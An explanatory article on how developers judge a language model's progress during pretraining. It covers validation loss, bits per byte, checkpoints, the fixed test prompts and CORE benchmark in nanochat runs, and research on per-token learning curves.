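# Checking what a language model has learned by asking it questions during training

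## What a partly trained model is and what it means to ask it a question

Developers can find out what a language model has learned before training ends by asking it questions. Every few thousand steps, they pause training, give the model the same prompt, such as "The capital of France is", and read its output to see whether it has changed. This check takes little compute and no expertise to read, and developers run it alongside two automatic measurements, the average prediction error on unseen text and the score on large sets of test questions. But a model halfway through training behaves differently from the chat assistants most people have used, so its replies have to be interpreted differently.

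### Tokens and the next-token distribution

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or part of a word, often with the preceding space attached. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

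The model outputs a next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. The textbook's example is the beginning "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut down to four tokens. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce a longer text, the program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Adding "all" raises the probability of "the" to 0.77. An answer such as "Charles Darwin" therefore takes at least two choices, and a completion of ten tokens takes ten, each of which depends on the ones before it.

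The probabilities come from a neural network, a long calculation whose behavior depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. *Time to train! Base training*, an online account of training a model with Andrej Karpathy's open-source program nanochat, describes a model that is small by current standards, with 1,879,048,192 parameters and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens.

### The training step and the loss

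Training starts from random parameters and changes them in small steps. In each step, the training program feeds the model a batch of text. At every position, the model uses the preceding tokens to produce a probability distribution for the next token, and the program compares that distribution with the actual next token. The program then calculates which direction to change each parameter to make the actual tokens more probable, and moves all the parameters slightly in those directions. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens.

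In the nanochat run, each step covered 524,288 tokens, or roughly 1,750 pages, and the whole run took 71,680 steps and just under 33 hours on eight rented processors. Each step updated the parameters using all of its tokens together, so a sentence about Paris contributed to an update along with half a million other tokens, most of them about something else.

During training, the model always receives the true text so far, even if its last prediction was bad. This is usually called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). When the model generates its own text to answer a question, a wrong token stays in place, and the model bases the rest of the completion on it.

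The measure of error is the loss. For a single token it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came:

loss = −ln p

Suppose the next word after "So long and thanks for" is "all", to which the model gave a probability of 0.44. The loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the word had been "that", to which the model gave a probability of 0.08, the loss would have been about 2.53. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss doesn't depend on how the model divided the remaining probability among the other tokens.

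An untrained model spreads its probability about evenly over the vocabulary, at least with modern ways of setting the starting values. Its loss is then the logarithm of the vocabulary size, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. For 65,536 tokens, that is about 11.1, which is the starting loss of a run like the one above.

Validation loss is the average of these single-token losses over text that the developers have kept out of training. If the text has N tokens,

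validation loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens

and lower is better. The program does not adjust any parameters while it measures. In the nanochat run it took the average over about 10.5 million tokens, once every 250 steps. The choice of text matters too, since the number describes prediction on that text and no other. For the open model family Olmo 3, according to *Byte Language Models* (2026), the validation set contains 18,523 documents drawn from web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit, program code and Wikipedia. The word "Paris" after "The capital of France is" would be one term among millions in such an average.

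Because the average runs over tokens, it depends on the tokenizer. A larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer and longer tokens, and each of them is harder to predict. To compare models with different tokenizers, developers often divide by the length of the text in bytes instead (a byte is the storage space of one plain English letter). The result is bits per byte, which nanochat's *loss evaluation* page computes as

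bits per byte = total loss ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

where the factor ln 2 converts natural logarithms into bits. *Parameter Golf* (2026), on a contest in training very compact models, supplies figures for a worked case. A vocabulary of 1,024 tokens yields about 2.4 bytes per token, and one of 8,192 about 3.7. The contest's starting model used the smaller vocabulary and scored 1.2244 bits per byte, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.04 per token. A model with the larger vocabulary would reach the same score with a loss of about 3.14 per token. On the per-token figure alone it would look much worse.

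Schaeffer and Koyejo show that bits per byte is not quite independent of the tokenizer, though many papers say it is. They scored untrained models, which should have tied because they had learned nothing, but on English web text the models with vocabularies of around 24,000 tokens scored best. This is a serious problem for anybody comparing two models with different tokenizers. It does not affect a comparison between two points in the same run on the same validation text, because the tokenizer stays fixed and bits per byte is just the per-token loss multiplied by a constant.

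### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints mainly so that a crashed run can resume. For this reason, nanochat's training script, *base_train.py*, also saves the internal state of the procedure that adjusts the parameters, the step number, the latest validation result and the current place in the training data. Asking the model a question later requires only the parameters, the network's design and the tokenizer.

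By default, the same script saves a checkpoint only at the end. It runs its test prompts on the model during training, but each step overwrites the previous parameters, so nobody can go back and ask an earlier version anything new. Research on the subject therefore relies heavily on the few developers who publish intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released every intermediate checkpoint of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with the training data. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses nine models from the Olmo, LLM360 and Pythia families and samples about 20 checkpoints from each, within the first trillion tokens of training. Even then, consecutive checkpoints can be tens of billions of tokens apart, and if an answer changes between them, the checkpoints alone cannot show exactly when.

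Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should treat any model, even a finished one, as a snapshot of a process. Examining the last snapshot may show why the model gave a certain output, but explaining why it came to behave that way requires the earlier ones.

### Why the question is usually an unfinished sentence

The training described so far produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Chat assistants start as base models and are then trained further on instructions, good responses and human preferences. A model questioned partway through training usually hasn't had this further training yet.

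The difference shows when somebody gives a base model an instruction. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two cases from OpenAI's early GPT models. One model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. Another, asked to translate "The small dog" into French, wrote in English that the small dog crossed the road. Both outputs are reasonable continuations of the text, since lists of similar assignments exist and so do stories about dogs.

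The developer therefore words the question so that the right answer is also a likely continuation. One way is to write an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of France is". Another is to write "Q:", the question, and then "A:", which works because the training text contains many lists of questions with their answers. A third is to put a few solved examples before the question. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave base models three question-and-answer pairs before the real question, so that a failure to follow instructions would not be mistaken for a failure at the task.

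A completion is still not an attempt to be right. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, raise this objection to tests of reasoning in base models. Training rewards the most plausible continuation, and plausible text includes mistakes. A good textbook may print a wrong answer to an exercise to explain the mistake, and a base model that reproduces this pattern will give a wrong answer by doing what its training rewarded.

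The objection is weaker for a simple fact, since most texts that name the capital of France name it correctly. But it still makes failures hard to interpret. If the model continues "The capital of France is" with "a city of two million people", it has described the capital without naming a city, so the developer doesn't learn whether it could have named Paris.

Base models and assistants have also become less distinct. Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on a further 100 billion chosen to strengthen particular skills. This second portion included instruction data and worked-out reasoning. A late checkpoint may answer directly where an earlier one rambled, simply because it has seen more text in which questions get direct answers.

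### Choosing one token

Producing text requires picking a token from the distribution. The simplest rule is the greedy choice, which always takes the most probable token. The alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so in the example above "that" would come up about 8 times in 100.

Temperature is a setting that makes sampling more or less adventurous. The network first produces a raw score for each token, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. With temperature T, the probability of a token with score u is exp(u/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the four-word vocabulary:

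| Token | Score | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Changing the temperature T changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one, so greedy choice, which always picks the top token, is usually called "temperature zero."

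The greedy choice has a poor reputation for ordinary writing because the text comes out generic and repetitive, but it is useful for checks during training because it removes chance. The same checkpoint and prompt give the same completion, so a different completion at the next checkpoint reflects a change in the parameters. The nanochat script completes its seven fixed prompts, including the one about France, at temperature zero. The completion does not show the margin between the chosen token and the runner-up. A token chosen at 0.44 to 0.33 looks the same as one chosen at 0.95 to 0.05, unless the developer scores the probabilities directly.

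### An invented example

The figures below are invented. They show the probabilities that one model might give to three possible next tokens after "The capital of France is", at three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | "the" | "London" | "Paris" | Greedy choice | Loss if "Paris" comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.12 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | the | 7.42 |
| Middle | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.13 | London | 2.04 |
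| Late | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.41 | Paris | 0.89 |

It is realistic for a common word to come first. The essay *How a model got its weights* reports experiments by Tyler Chang and colleagues in which small models' predictions first resembled plain word frequencies, around step 1,000, and only later reflected sequences of two, three or more words. The rest of the table is arithmetic. The loss for "Paris" falls far more between the early and middle checkpoints than it does afterwards, even though the answer is still wrong at the middle checkpoint. Someone who reads only the completions would place the progress in the later interval, when "Paris" overtook "London".

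Between answering "London" and answering "Paris", the model may have learned to link France with its capital, or only that "Paris" is a frequent word in sentences that mention France. The correct answer at the late checkpoint is also only one completion of one sentence. It doesn't show whether the model would answer "Paris" to a differently worded question, or would still give that answer after another thousand training steps.

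## How developers read completions during a training run

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, the open-source program used for the training run described above, gives the unfinished model the same few prompts at regular intervals and prints the completions. Karpathy released it in October 2025 as a complete kit for building a small chat assistant. According to Willison (2025), its about 8,000 lines of code can produce a 561-million-parameter conversational model for roughly $100, the price of renting eight processors for four hours. At that price, several people have repeated the training and published what their models wrote.

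### Seven prompts every 2,000 steps

The training script of nanochat contains seven prompts:

| Prompt | Correct continuation | What the prompt calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | Paris | A well-known fact |
| The chemical symbol of gold is | Au | A well-known fact |
| If yesterday was Friday, then tomorrow will be | Sunday | Counting two days ahead |
| The opposite of hot is | cold | The meaning of a common word |
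| The planets of the solar system are: | The eight names | A list that many texts repeat |
| My favorite color is | Any color | Nothing beyond a sensible word |
| If 5*x + 3 = 13, then x is | 2 | Solving an equation |

The script runs the prompts every 2,000 steps and once more after the last step. It skips step 0, so it never shows the random output of an untrained model. It begins each prompt with a special token that marks the start of a document, and the model then generates up to 16 tokens at temperature zero.

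The script sends the validation loss and benchmark score to a monitoring service that graphs them, but only prints the completions on the screen. So a developer who loses the printed log usually has no record of how the answers changed.

Eric Silberstein, who trained the model with 1.88 billion parameters, gives the full schedule of checks in *Time to train! Base training*:

| Interval | Check | Material |
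|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | Training loss and processing speed | The training batches themselves |
| 250 steps | Validation loss | About 10.5 million tokens |
| 2,000 steps | The CORE benchmark | Up to 500 questions from each of 22 tasks |
| 2,000 steps | The seven prompts | Up to 10 new tokens per prompt |

In a run of 71,680 steps, the model completes the prompts 36 times. At ten tokens per completion, it writes at most 2,520 tokens in total, which takes very little compute. The benchmark takes enough compute that Silberstein could see a dip in the graphs of processor use every 2,000 steps.

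### What the CORE score measures

CORE comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing collections of training text. Its researchers chose 22 of 53 test tasks for base models because they gave a steady signal even for small models. CORE therefore suits a model early in training, which would do little better than guess on harder tests. Together, the tasks contain 91,037 questions, according to *CORE*, a chapter of the book Silberstein is writing.

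The tasks use different scoring methods. *MoME* (2026), a paper on language model design that uses nanochat's version of CORE, lists Jeopardy trivia and questions from the public database Wikidata among the completion tasks. In both, the model sees ten solved examples and then continues the text of a new question. Its answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly.

In a multiple-choice task, the evaluation program attaches each option to the question in turn and computes the model's average loss over that option's tokens. The option with the lowest loss counts as the model's choice, so the model doesn't have to write anything. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) explains that a few tasks instead offer several beginnings for the same ending, and the program picks the beginning with the lowest loss.

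A model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. CORE corrects for this separately in each task. If a is the share of questions the model got right and r is the share that random guessing would get right, then

centered accuracy = (a − r) ÷ (1 − r)

Centered accuracy is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect result. In Silberstein's example, a model that gets 30% of four-option questions right scores (0.30 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 0.067. A model that does worse than guessing gets a negative score. For a completion task, the guessing rate is practically zero, because a random guess would almost never produce "Charles Darwin", so centered accuracy is the share of right answers.

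The CORE score is the plain average of the 22 centered accuracies, so every task has the same weight regardless of its size. There are 230 law school logic puzzles and 10,570 reading questions from the SQuAD data set, so one logic puzzle moves the score about 46 times as much as one reading question, even before the correction for guessing. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a scene, counts twice, once with solved examples and once without.

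A CORE score is easier to interpret next to other models' scores, because a score of 0.30 doesn't mean that the model got 30% of the questions right. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, scored 0.26, according to *Build Karapathy's NanoCHAT from scratch Free Using AMD Credits*, a blog post on repeating Karpathy's training. In *DataComp-LM*, Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.576. Researchers still use nanochat's version of the score to compare designs for small models, for instance in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026).

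### Silberstein's 32-layer run

*Introduction*, the first chapter of the book, recounts that Silberstein rewrote nanochat by hand and trained a 20-layer model before starting on the 32-layer one. (Layers are the network's successive stages of calculation, and nanochat models are identified by how many they have.) The 32-layer model took 33 hours to train and cost about $782 in rented computing. Karpathy's own 32-layer run was similar, taking the same time and costing about $800, according to the project description in *nanochat*.

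The CORE benchmark score rose throughout training, from 0.15 at step 2,000 to 0.22 around step 12,000 and 0.30 at the end. Progress on single tasks was less even. The score for matching brackets nearly doubled and then fell back. On SQuAD, where the model has to pull a short answer out of a passage, the score rose from 6% at the first check to 25% around step 12,000 and 44% at the end.

At step 2,000, the seven completions were already much better than those of a small practice model, which Silberstein had trained on only 72 million tokens and which put the word "important" almost everywhere. But they were not much better at step 14,000. Silberstein took this as a reminder that spot checks can't replace a thorough evaluation.

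There were probably too few prompts to show the improvement that the benchmark measured. Only six have a right answer, and one of these can't show progress if the model already completes it correctly at the first check or if it stays too hard throughout the run. The model never solved the equation, for example. An improvement between steps 2,000 and 14,000 could therefore have appeared on only a few prompts.

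Reading the completions also takes some care. After reading the output of step 14,000, Silberstein looked up the number 79 and confirmed that it is the atomic number of gold. The prompt was for the chemical symbol, so the model had probably added the number as extra information. Silberstein also joked that a day between Friday and Saturday would be nice, presumably because the model had answered the weekday prompt with "Saturday".

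The model completed that prompt correctly at step 62,000 and at several checks before it, but got it wrong after the last step, even though the validation loss had kept falling. A developer who looked at only one of these two checkpoints, step 62,000 or the finished model, would have concluded either that the model could count days or that it had never learned to.

Large sets of questions also have sampling error, but a developer can estimate its size. The 44% on SQuAD came from a sample of 500 questions, and Silberstein got 40% on the complete set. With 500 questions and a true rate of 40%, the typical error is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 500), or 2.2 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a gap of four points. The overall CORE score was 0.30 on the complete set too, since errors in different tasks partly cancel out. With only six prompts, one changed answer moves the share of correct answers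 by 17 points.

After training, Silberstein also read a random selection of the model's answers to SQuAD questions. One question asked for a proposal that would let the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change respond faster to new evidence. The expected answer was a kind of living Wikipedia. The benchmark counted the model's answer, "a full-time staff", as wrong, although it was another proposal from the same passage and Silberstein considered it just as good.

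When asked which film first made Steven Spielberg successful, the model answered "The Partridge Family", a television series that the passage also mentions. The right answer was "Duel", which appeared when Silberstein sampled a few more answers at temperature 1. The benchmark scores this miss the same as the earlier one, but only this one was a real mistake, and even here the model assigned the right answer a fair probability. Reading completions therefore also helps developers check the benchmark.

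### A 20-layer model that puts Paris in the south

At the end of a run, nanochat writes what Karpathy calls a report card, a file with the settings, the scores and the final completions. ffcai (2025), in *nanochat training report*, published one for a 20-layer model with 561 million parameters. The model had trained for 21,400 steps on 11.2 billion tokens, in just under three hours. Its completions were as follows:

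| Prompt | Completion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France | "Paris. It is located in the south of France. It is the largest city" | Right, then wrong |
| Gold | "Au. The chemical symbol of silver is Ag. The chemical symbol of copper is" | Right |
| Weekday | "Monday. If tomorrow is Monday, then tomorrow will be Tuesday. If tomorrow is" | Wrong |
| Opposite | "cold. The opposite of cold is hot. The opposite of hot is cold." | Right |
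| Planets | "Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune," | Right |
| Color | "blue. I love it. I love it. I love it. I love" | No right answer |
| Equation | "a factor of 5. If 5x + 3 =" | Wrong |

The model got four out of six right if we count only the first words of each completion. A reader of this list might well conclude that the model knows the basic facts and has trouble only with reasoning.

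The model looked weaker on the benchmarks, scoring 0.53 on the Wikidata questions and 0.12 on Jeopardy. Both are completion tasks, so it answered about half of the simple factual questions and about one in eight of the trivia questions correctly. It had learned a lot of facts but was still missing most of the less familiar ones.

The four correct completions all rely on very common facts. Almost any large collection of web text will give the capital of France, the symbol for gold and the order of the planets many times. The model named all eight planets correctly in a row, but it may have learned them as one fixed sequence, since texts nearly always list them in the same order. To find out how much a model has learned, a developer would also need prompts about rarer facts.

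Scores on other parts of CORE were further from what the completions suggest. The model scored 0.54 on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, which corresponds to about 65% right before the correction for guessing. It scored 0.24 on reading questions from SQuAD and −0.11, which is below the task's baseline, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Its average over all 22 tasks was 0.21.

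The completion about France shows how much a developer's reading can depend on where the text stops. The model's first word correctly names the capital, but the completion then places Paris in the south of France, when it is in the northern half of the country. If nanochat had generated only one token, the developer would have seen only the correct answer. Silberstein's limit of ten tokens would have ended the text just after "the south of France", just long enough to include the mistake.

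The completion shows that the model could name the capital without reliably producing another basic fact about it. It doesn't show that the model had a settled belief about where Paris is, because "the south of France" is a very common phrase in English, and "south" may have been only slightly more probable than "north".

A different 20-layer model gave different answers, which appear in the blog post on repeating Karpathy's training. The France prompt leads to Paris again, this time described as the second-largest city in Europe, which is doubtful at best. The weekday is "Saturday" and the favorite color is red. The equation ends with "a positive integer", which is true of the solution, 2, but doesn't solve the equation. The post borrows from Karpathy's own walkthrough, so these completions may come from Karpathy's model and not from the run in the post.

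Both runs got the same four prompts right and the same two wrong, but their wrong answers differed. The benchmark scores were more stable. The run in the blog post reached a full CORE score of 0.20, against 0.21 for ffcai's, and scored 0.52 against 0.53 on the Wikidata questions. A developer who repeats the training of a model this size can expect about the same score, but not the same wrong answer about the weekday.

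### Printed samples before and after nanochat

Developers printed samples during training long before nanochat. In 2015 Karpathy published an essay on recurrent neural networks, an older type of model, which he had trained to predict text one character at a time. The essay included samples from different stages of training, and the output after 100 rounds was still a jumble of letters. BigScience, the research collaboration that trained the open model BLOOM in 2022, later collected outputs from its run in an online Bloom Book. LLM360, a project that publishes models with their intermediate checkpoints, put up a gallery where visitors can compare outputs from different checkpoints.

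Giles Thomas repeated Karpathy's old demonstration with a more modern model in *How an LLM becomes more coherent as we train it* (2026). The model had 163 million parameters and trained for two days on about 3.2 billion tokens of web text. Thomas saved 57 checkpoints and had each one continue the words "Every effort moves you" by 20 tokens. Some of the results:

| Step | Tokens seen | Part of the continuation |
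|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "enormous initially speculative" |
| 617 | 61 million | "and to was, in the, a, The" |
| 1,234 | 121 million | "take the rest of the mainstay in all of his team" |
| 2,468 | 243 million | "to a different country" |
| 10,489 | 1.03 billion | "to be the best that you will ever have" |
| 33,164 | 3.26 billion | "and you're rewarded, but not to your potential" |

The untrained model picked tokens at random. By step 617 it had learned which tokens are common, and soon afterwards it produced phrases. At step 10,489, about a third of the way through, the text was fairly coherent, and Thomas describes the rest of the run as refinement. Most of the drop in loss had also happened by then.

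Thomas sampled at temperature 1, so chance accounts for some of the difference between any two of these outputs. At step 27,765, for example, the model ended the document after a few words and started a new one about hip hop, but a second sample from the same checkpoint might have continued normally. The change from jumbled words to sentences is far too large for chance to explain.

These figures also help to explain why Silberstein saw so little change. The first nanochat check, at step 2,000, comes after about 1.05 billion tokens, almost exactly the amount Thomas's model had seen when it was writing coherent text. Silberstein's model was more than ten times as large and had different training text, so the two runs are only roughly comparable. But the most visible part of the learning was probably over before nanochat printed anything. After that, the model mostly gained knowledge and accuracy,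 which are hard to judge from a few sentences. A developer who wants to watch fluency develop would need to run the prompts much more often in the first few thousand steps.

Thomas's prompt can also show only fluency, because "Every effort moves you" has no correct continuation. Thomas points this out at the end, explaining that the remaining two thirds of the training are worthwhile because a developer wants "The capital of France is" to lead to "Paris" rather than a plausible wrong answer like "Rouen".

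### What developers gain from reading completions

Silberstein describes the seven prompts as a "sanity check", a quick test of whether anything is badly wrong, and they work well for this. After a billion tokens, a model of this kind writes recognizable English if training is working. If it still repeats one word or produces strings of unrelated tokens, the developer knows within seconds that something has failed and can stop the run. In Silberstein's case, stopping then would have saved about $760 of the $782.

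Completions can also reveal faults that the loss doesn't. The program computes validation loss from token numbers without turning them back into words. To print a completion, it has to encode a prompt, generate tokens one at a time and decode them into text, so a mistake in any of these steps will show up on the screen. HarleyCooper (2025), in *nanochat*, reported such a fault in a model that had already finished training. The model produced gibberish because the published tokenizer files no longer matched its parameters, a mismatch that the loss curve from training could not have revealed.

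Completions also make progress easy to see. A small drop in validation loss means little to most people, and a CORE score of 0.22 needs a long explanation, but anyone can tell the difference between "and to was, in the" and a complete sentence. Silberstein includes the prompts mainly for this reason, and warns against reading too much into a handful of them.

The prompts are most informative during base training. In the next stage, which *Mid-training* describes, nanochat turns the model into an assistant by training it on about 460,000 general conversations and other material. In one of these conversations, the user asks for the capital of France and the assistant answers Paris. If the model answers correctly after that stage, the developer can no longer tell whether it learned the fact from web text or from that conversation.

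## What the average next-word error shows and what it hides

Validation loss can keep falling while a particular answer gets worse, as it did with the weekday prompt in Silberstein's run. Hardly any of the millions of tokens in the average depend on any one fact or skill. A lower loss means the model predicts text better overall, but researchers have to split up the average to find out which predictions improved.

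### One fact in ten million tokens

Suppose the validation text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" once, and the model raises the probability of "Paris" there from 0.01 to 0.90. The loss for that token falls from 4.61 to 0.11, a change of

ln(0.90 ÷ 0.01) = ln 90 ≈ 4.5

The average in nanochat covers 10,485,760 tokens, so if nothing else changes, it falls by

4.5 ÷ 10,485,760 ≈ 0.0000004

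The average changes much more than this in ordinary training. *DecoderStack d24*, a page about a 1.38-billion-parameter variant of nanochat, lists a validation error of 0.7472 bits per byte at step 4,000 and 0.7269 at step 5,000. At about 4.8 bytes per token, which the other figures on the page imply, the loss per token fell by about 0.067 over those thousand steps. That is about 0.00007 per step, more than 150 times the contribution of the fact about Paris. Even if the validation text named the capital of France a hundred times, learning that fact would lower the average by less than one ordinary step does.

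Tiny improvements on common words add up to a far larger drop in the average than the improvement on "Paris". Suppose "the" makes up 4% of the tokens and the model raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.51 each time. This lowers the average as much as 1,800 improvements like the one on "Paris", but nobody reading the completions would notice it.

The average can also stay the same while the model learns one fact and loses another. If the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.01 to 0.90 and that of "Au", in a sentence about gold, falls from 0.90 to 0.01, the two changes cancel exactly. A fact that never appears in the validation text has no direct effect on the loss.

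Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove an extreme version of this for a broad class of Transformers, the network design behind most current language models. Suppose a model can correctly and confidently copy the beginning of some endless string of zeros and ones, however long that beginning is. Then for any sufficiently long beginning, there is another string, different in one digit, that the model copies wrongly with almost the same average loss. Changing one digit among thousands barely affects the model's predictions, so it makes one mistake, and the average spreads that mistake over the whole string. In a test with Google's Gemma 3 4B, the average losses on a row of zeros and on the same row ending in a one grew closer as the rows got longer, while the chance of copying the second row correctly fell sharply.

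### The Rome and Paris argument

*Process vs. Product*, an essay on the blog *Am I Stronger Yet?* written when GPT-4 was the most advanced model, makes a different objection to the average. Training gives every word equal weight, whatever its importance. The essay argues that if the training text is "The capital of France is Paris", then "The capital city of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome" are equally good predictions, since each differs from the text by one word.

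The loss is an average that gives no extra weight to the words that matter most to a reader. Most positions in a text involve grammar, wording and style, so most of the training signal does too. The essay cites a Microsoft researcher's remark that reasoning comes up only once every 20 or 30 words.

The training program goes through the actual text and takes the probability that the model gave to each actual token. It never compares two finished sentences or counts the words in which they differ. In the invented example below, the model gives "city" a probability of 0.05 after "The capital", and "Rome" a probability of 0.90 at the end.

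| Text so far | Actual next token | Its probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital | of | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| The capital of France is | Paris | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The mistake about the capital adds about 20 times as much to the loss as the slight uncertainty about the wording. It also leads to a larger correction, even though both positions have equal weight in the average. In Veličković and colleagues' derivation, the adjustment at each position depends on the gap between the predicted probabilities and the target, which is 1 for the actual token and 0 for all others. The gap is 0.20 for "of" and 0.99 for "Paris".

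The essay's example also looks at only one text. Across a large collection, some sentences continue "The capital" with "of" and others with "city". If the split is 90 to 10, a model gets the lowest average loss by giving the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so training teaches it to keep both options. But hardly any text says that the capital of France is Rome, so training pushes the probability of "Rome" toward zero.

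The loss depends only on the probability the model gave the actual next word, so it is 4.61 at the last position whether the model favored "Rome", the wrong city, or "located", the start of a description. A developer would have to read the completion or look up the other probabilities to tell these cases apart.

### When the more accurate model has the higher loss

Since confident mistakes are so costly, loss can rank two models in the opposite order from their accuracy. Veličković and colleagues work this out for a model that chooses between two answers. It always has the same confidence c in its choice and is right in a share a of the cases, so

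loss = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

A model with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.80 has a loss of 0.50. A model with 85% accuracy and a confidence of 0.99 has a higher loss, 0.70, even though it gets more answers right. At that confidence, it would need more than 89% accuracy to have the lower loss.

To see how often this happens, the researchers trained a Transformer to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, checkpoints with lower loss tended to have higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 digits, eight times the longest in training, higher loss tended to go with higher accuracy, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst losses. The problem is therefore most likely to occur on text unlike the training text. Developers may not notice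 it, because they usually validate on the same kind of text they train on.

### Learning curves of single tokens

In an early study of individual tokens, *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) looked at six models from OPT, a family that Meta released in 2022. The models had 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The researchers measured each token's perplexity at successive checkpoints. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10. The average perplexity declined steadily, but some tokens' perplexity had stopped changing and others' was rising. The tokens whose perplexity had stopped changing were mostly prepositions, determiners such as "the", and punctuation.

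Xia and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from 74 tasks. Larger models gave a higher probability to both the correct and the incorrect options, and accuracy improved because the gap between them widened. A developer who tracks only the loss on a correct answer, such as "Paris", could see it fall steadily while the probability of a wrong answer, such as "London", rises just as much.

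Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, made the most detailed study of this kind. They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times on web text, each time with different random starting parameters and a different data order. They saved 222 checkpoints per run, many of them early in training, and measured each checkpoint's loss on one million tokens that were not used in training. These measurements give a separate learning curve for each token, given the text before it.

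The average loss declined smoothly, but the curves for many individual tokens rose or fell suddenly, often at the same points in training in all five runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. The data came in a different order in each run, so a particular batch of text can't explain these sudden changes. Chang and colleagues conclude that some things become learnable only after the model has reached a certain state.

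The model's predictions of some tokens got much worse before they got better. The researchers found 269 tokens that ended among the best-predicted 5% but also had some of the largest total increases in loss during training. In 92% of these cases, the loss suddenly rose by more than 2.5 bits, cutting the probability of the right token to less than a fifth of its earlier value, and later recovered. The model may be predicting text better overall while giving this one continuation less probability, so such a rise isn't always a fault.

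An early fall in loss doesn't always mean the model has learned something, either. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that their measure placed among the first learned, even though each was very unlikely after the words just before it. For most of these tokens, loss reached its lowest point within the first 1,000 steps and then rose, and 96% of the 122 never became much more predictable than chance.

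### From word frequencies to longer sequences

The same runs also show what the models were learning while the average fell. For this, Chang and colleagues compared them with n-gram models, an older and much simpler kind of language model that predicts a word from counts. A unigram model uses only the frequency of each word. A bigram model uses the word before it:

probability of "Paris" after "is" = count of "is Paris" ÷ count of "is"

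An n-gram model predicts the next word from the previous n − 1 words. After "The capital of France is", a bigram model uses only "is", so it makes the same prediction for every country. A 5-gram model uses "capital of France is" and can predict "Paris" if the training text contains that phrase often enough.

The neural models' predictions first resembled plain word frequencies, then came closest to those of 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order. Their output changed accordingly. At step 100, 99.8% of it consisted of "the", commas and periods. At step 1,000, 86.5% of the completions contained "of the first", and by step 10,000 most were coherent sentences.

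In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested whether this pattern holds more widely, using 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models included Transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. For each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how far three simple quantities could account for the probability the model gave a word: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it.

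All the models went through the same phases. First, frequency and similarity in meaning both became much stronger influences. Then frequency lost influence while 5-gram probability gained it. After that, the changes slowed. When frequency mattered most, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. Later they explained less, but still at least half, even in the largest models.

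Much of the early drop in loss comes from learning which words are common and which often follow each other. A model can do this without learning the capital of any country. The later phases are harder to interpret, because a model that has learned only the phrase "capital of France is Paris" can still answer a question about France's capital correctly. A model whose predictions resemble those of an n-gram model also doesn't necessarily work by counting phrases.

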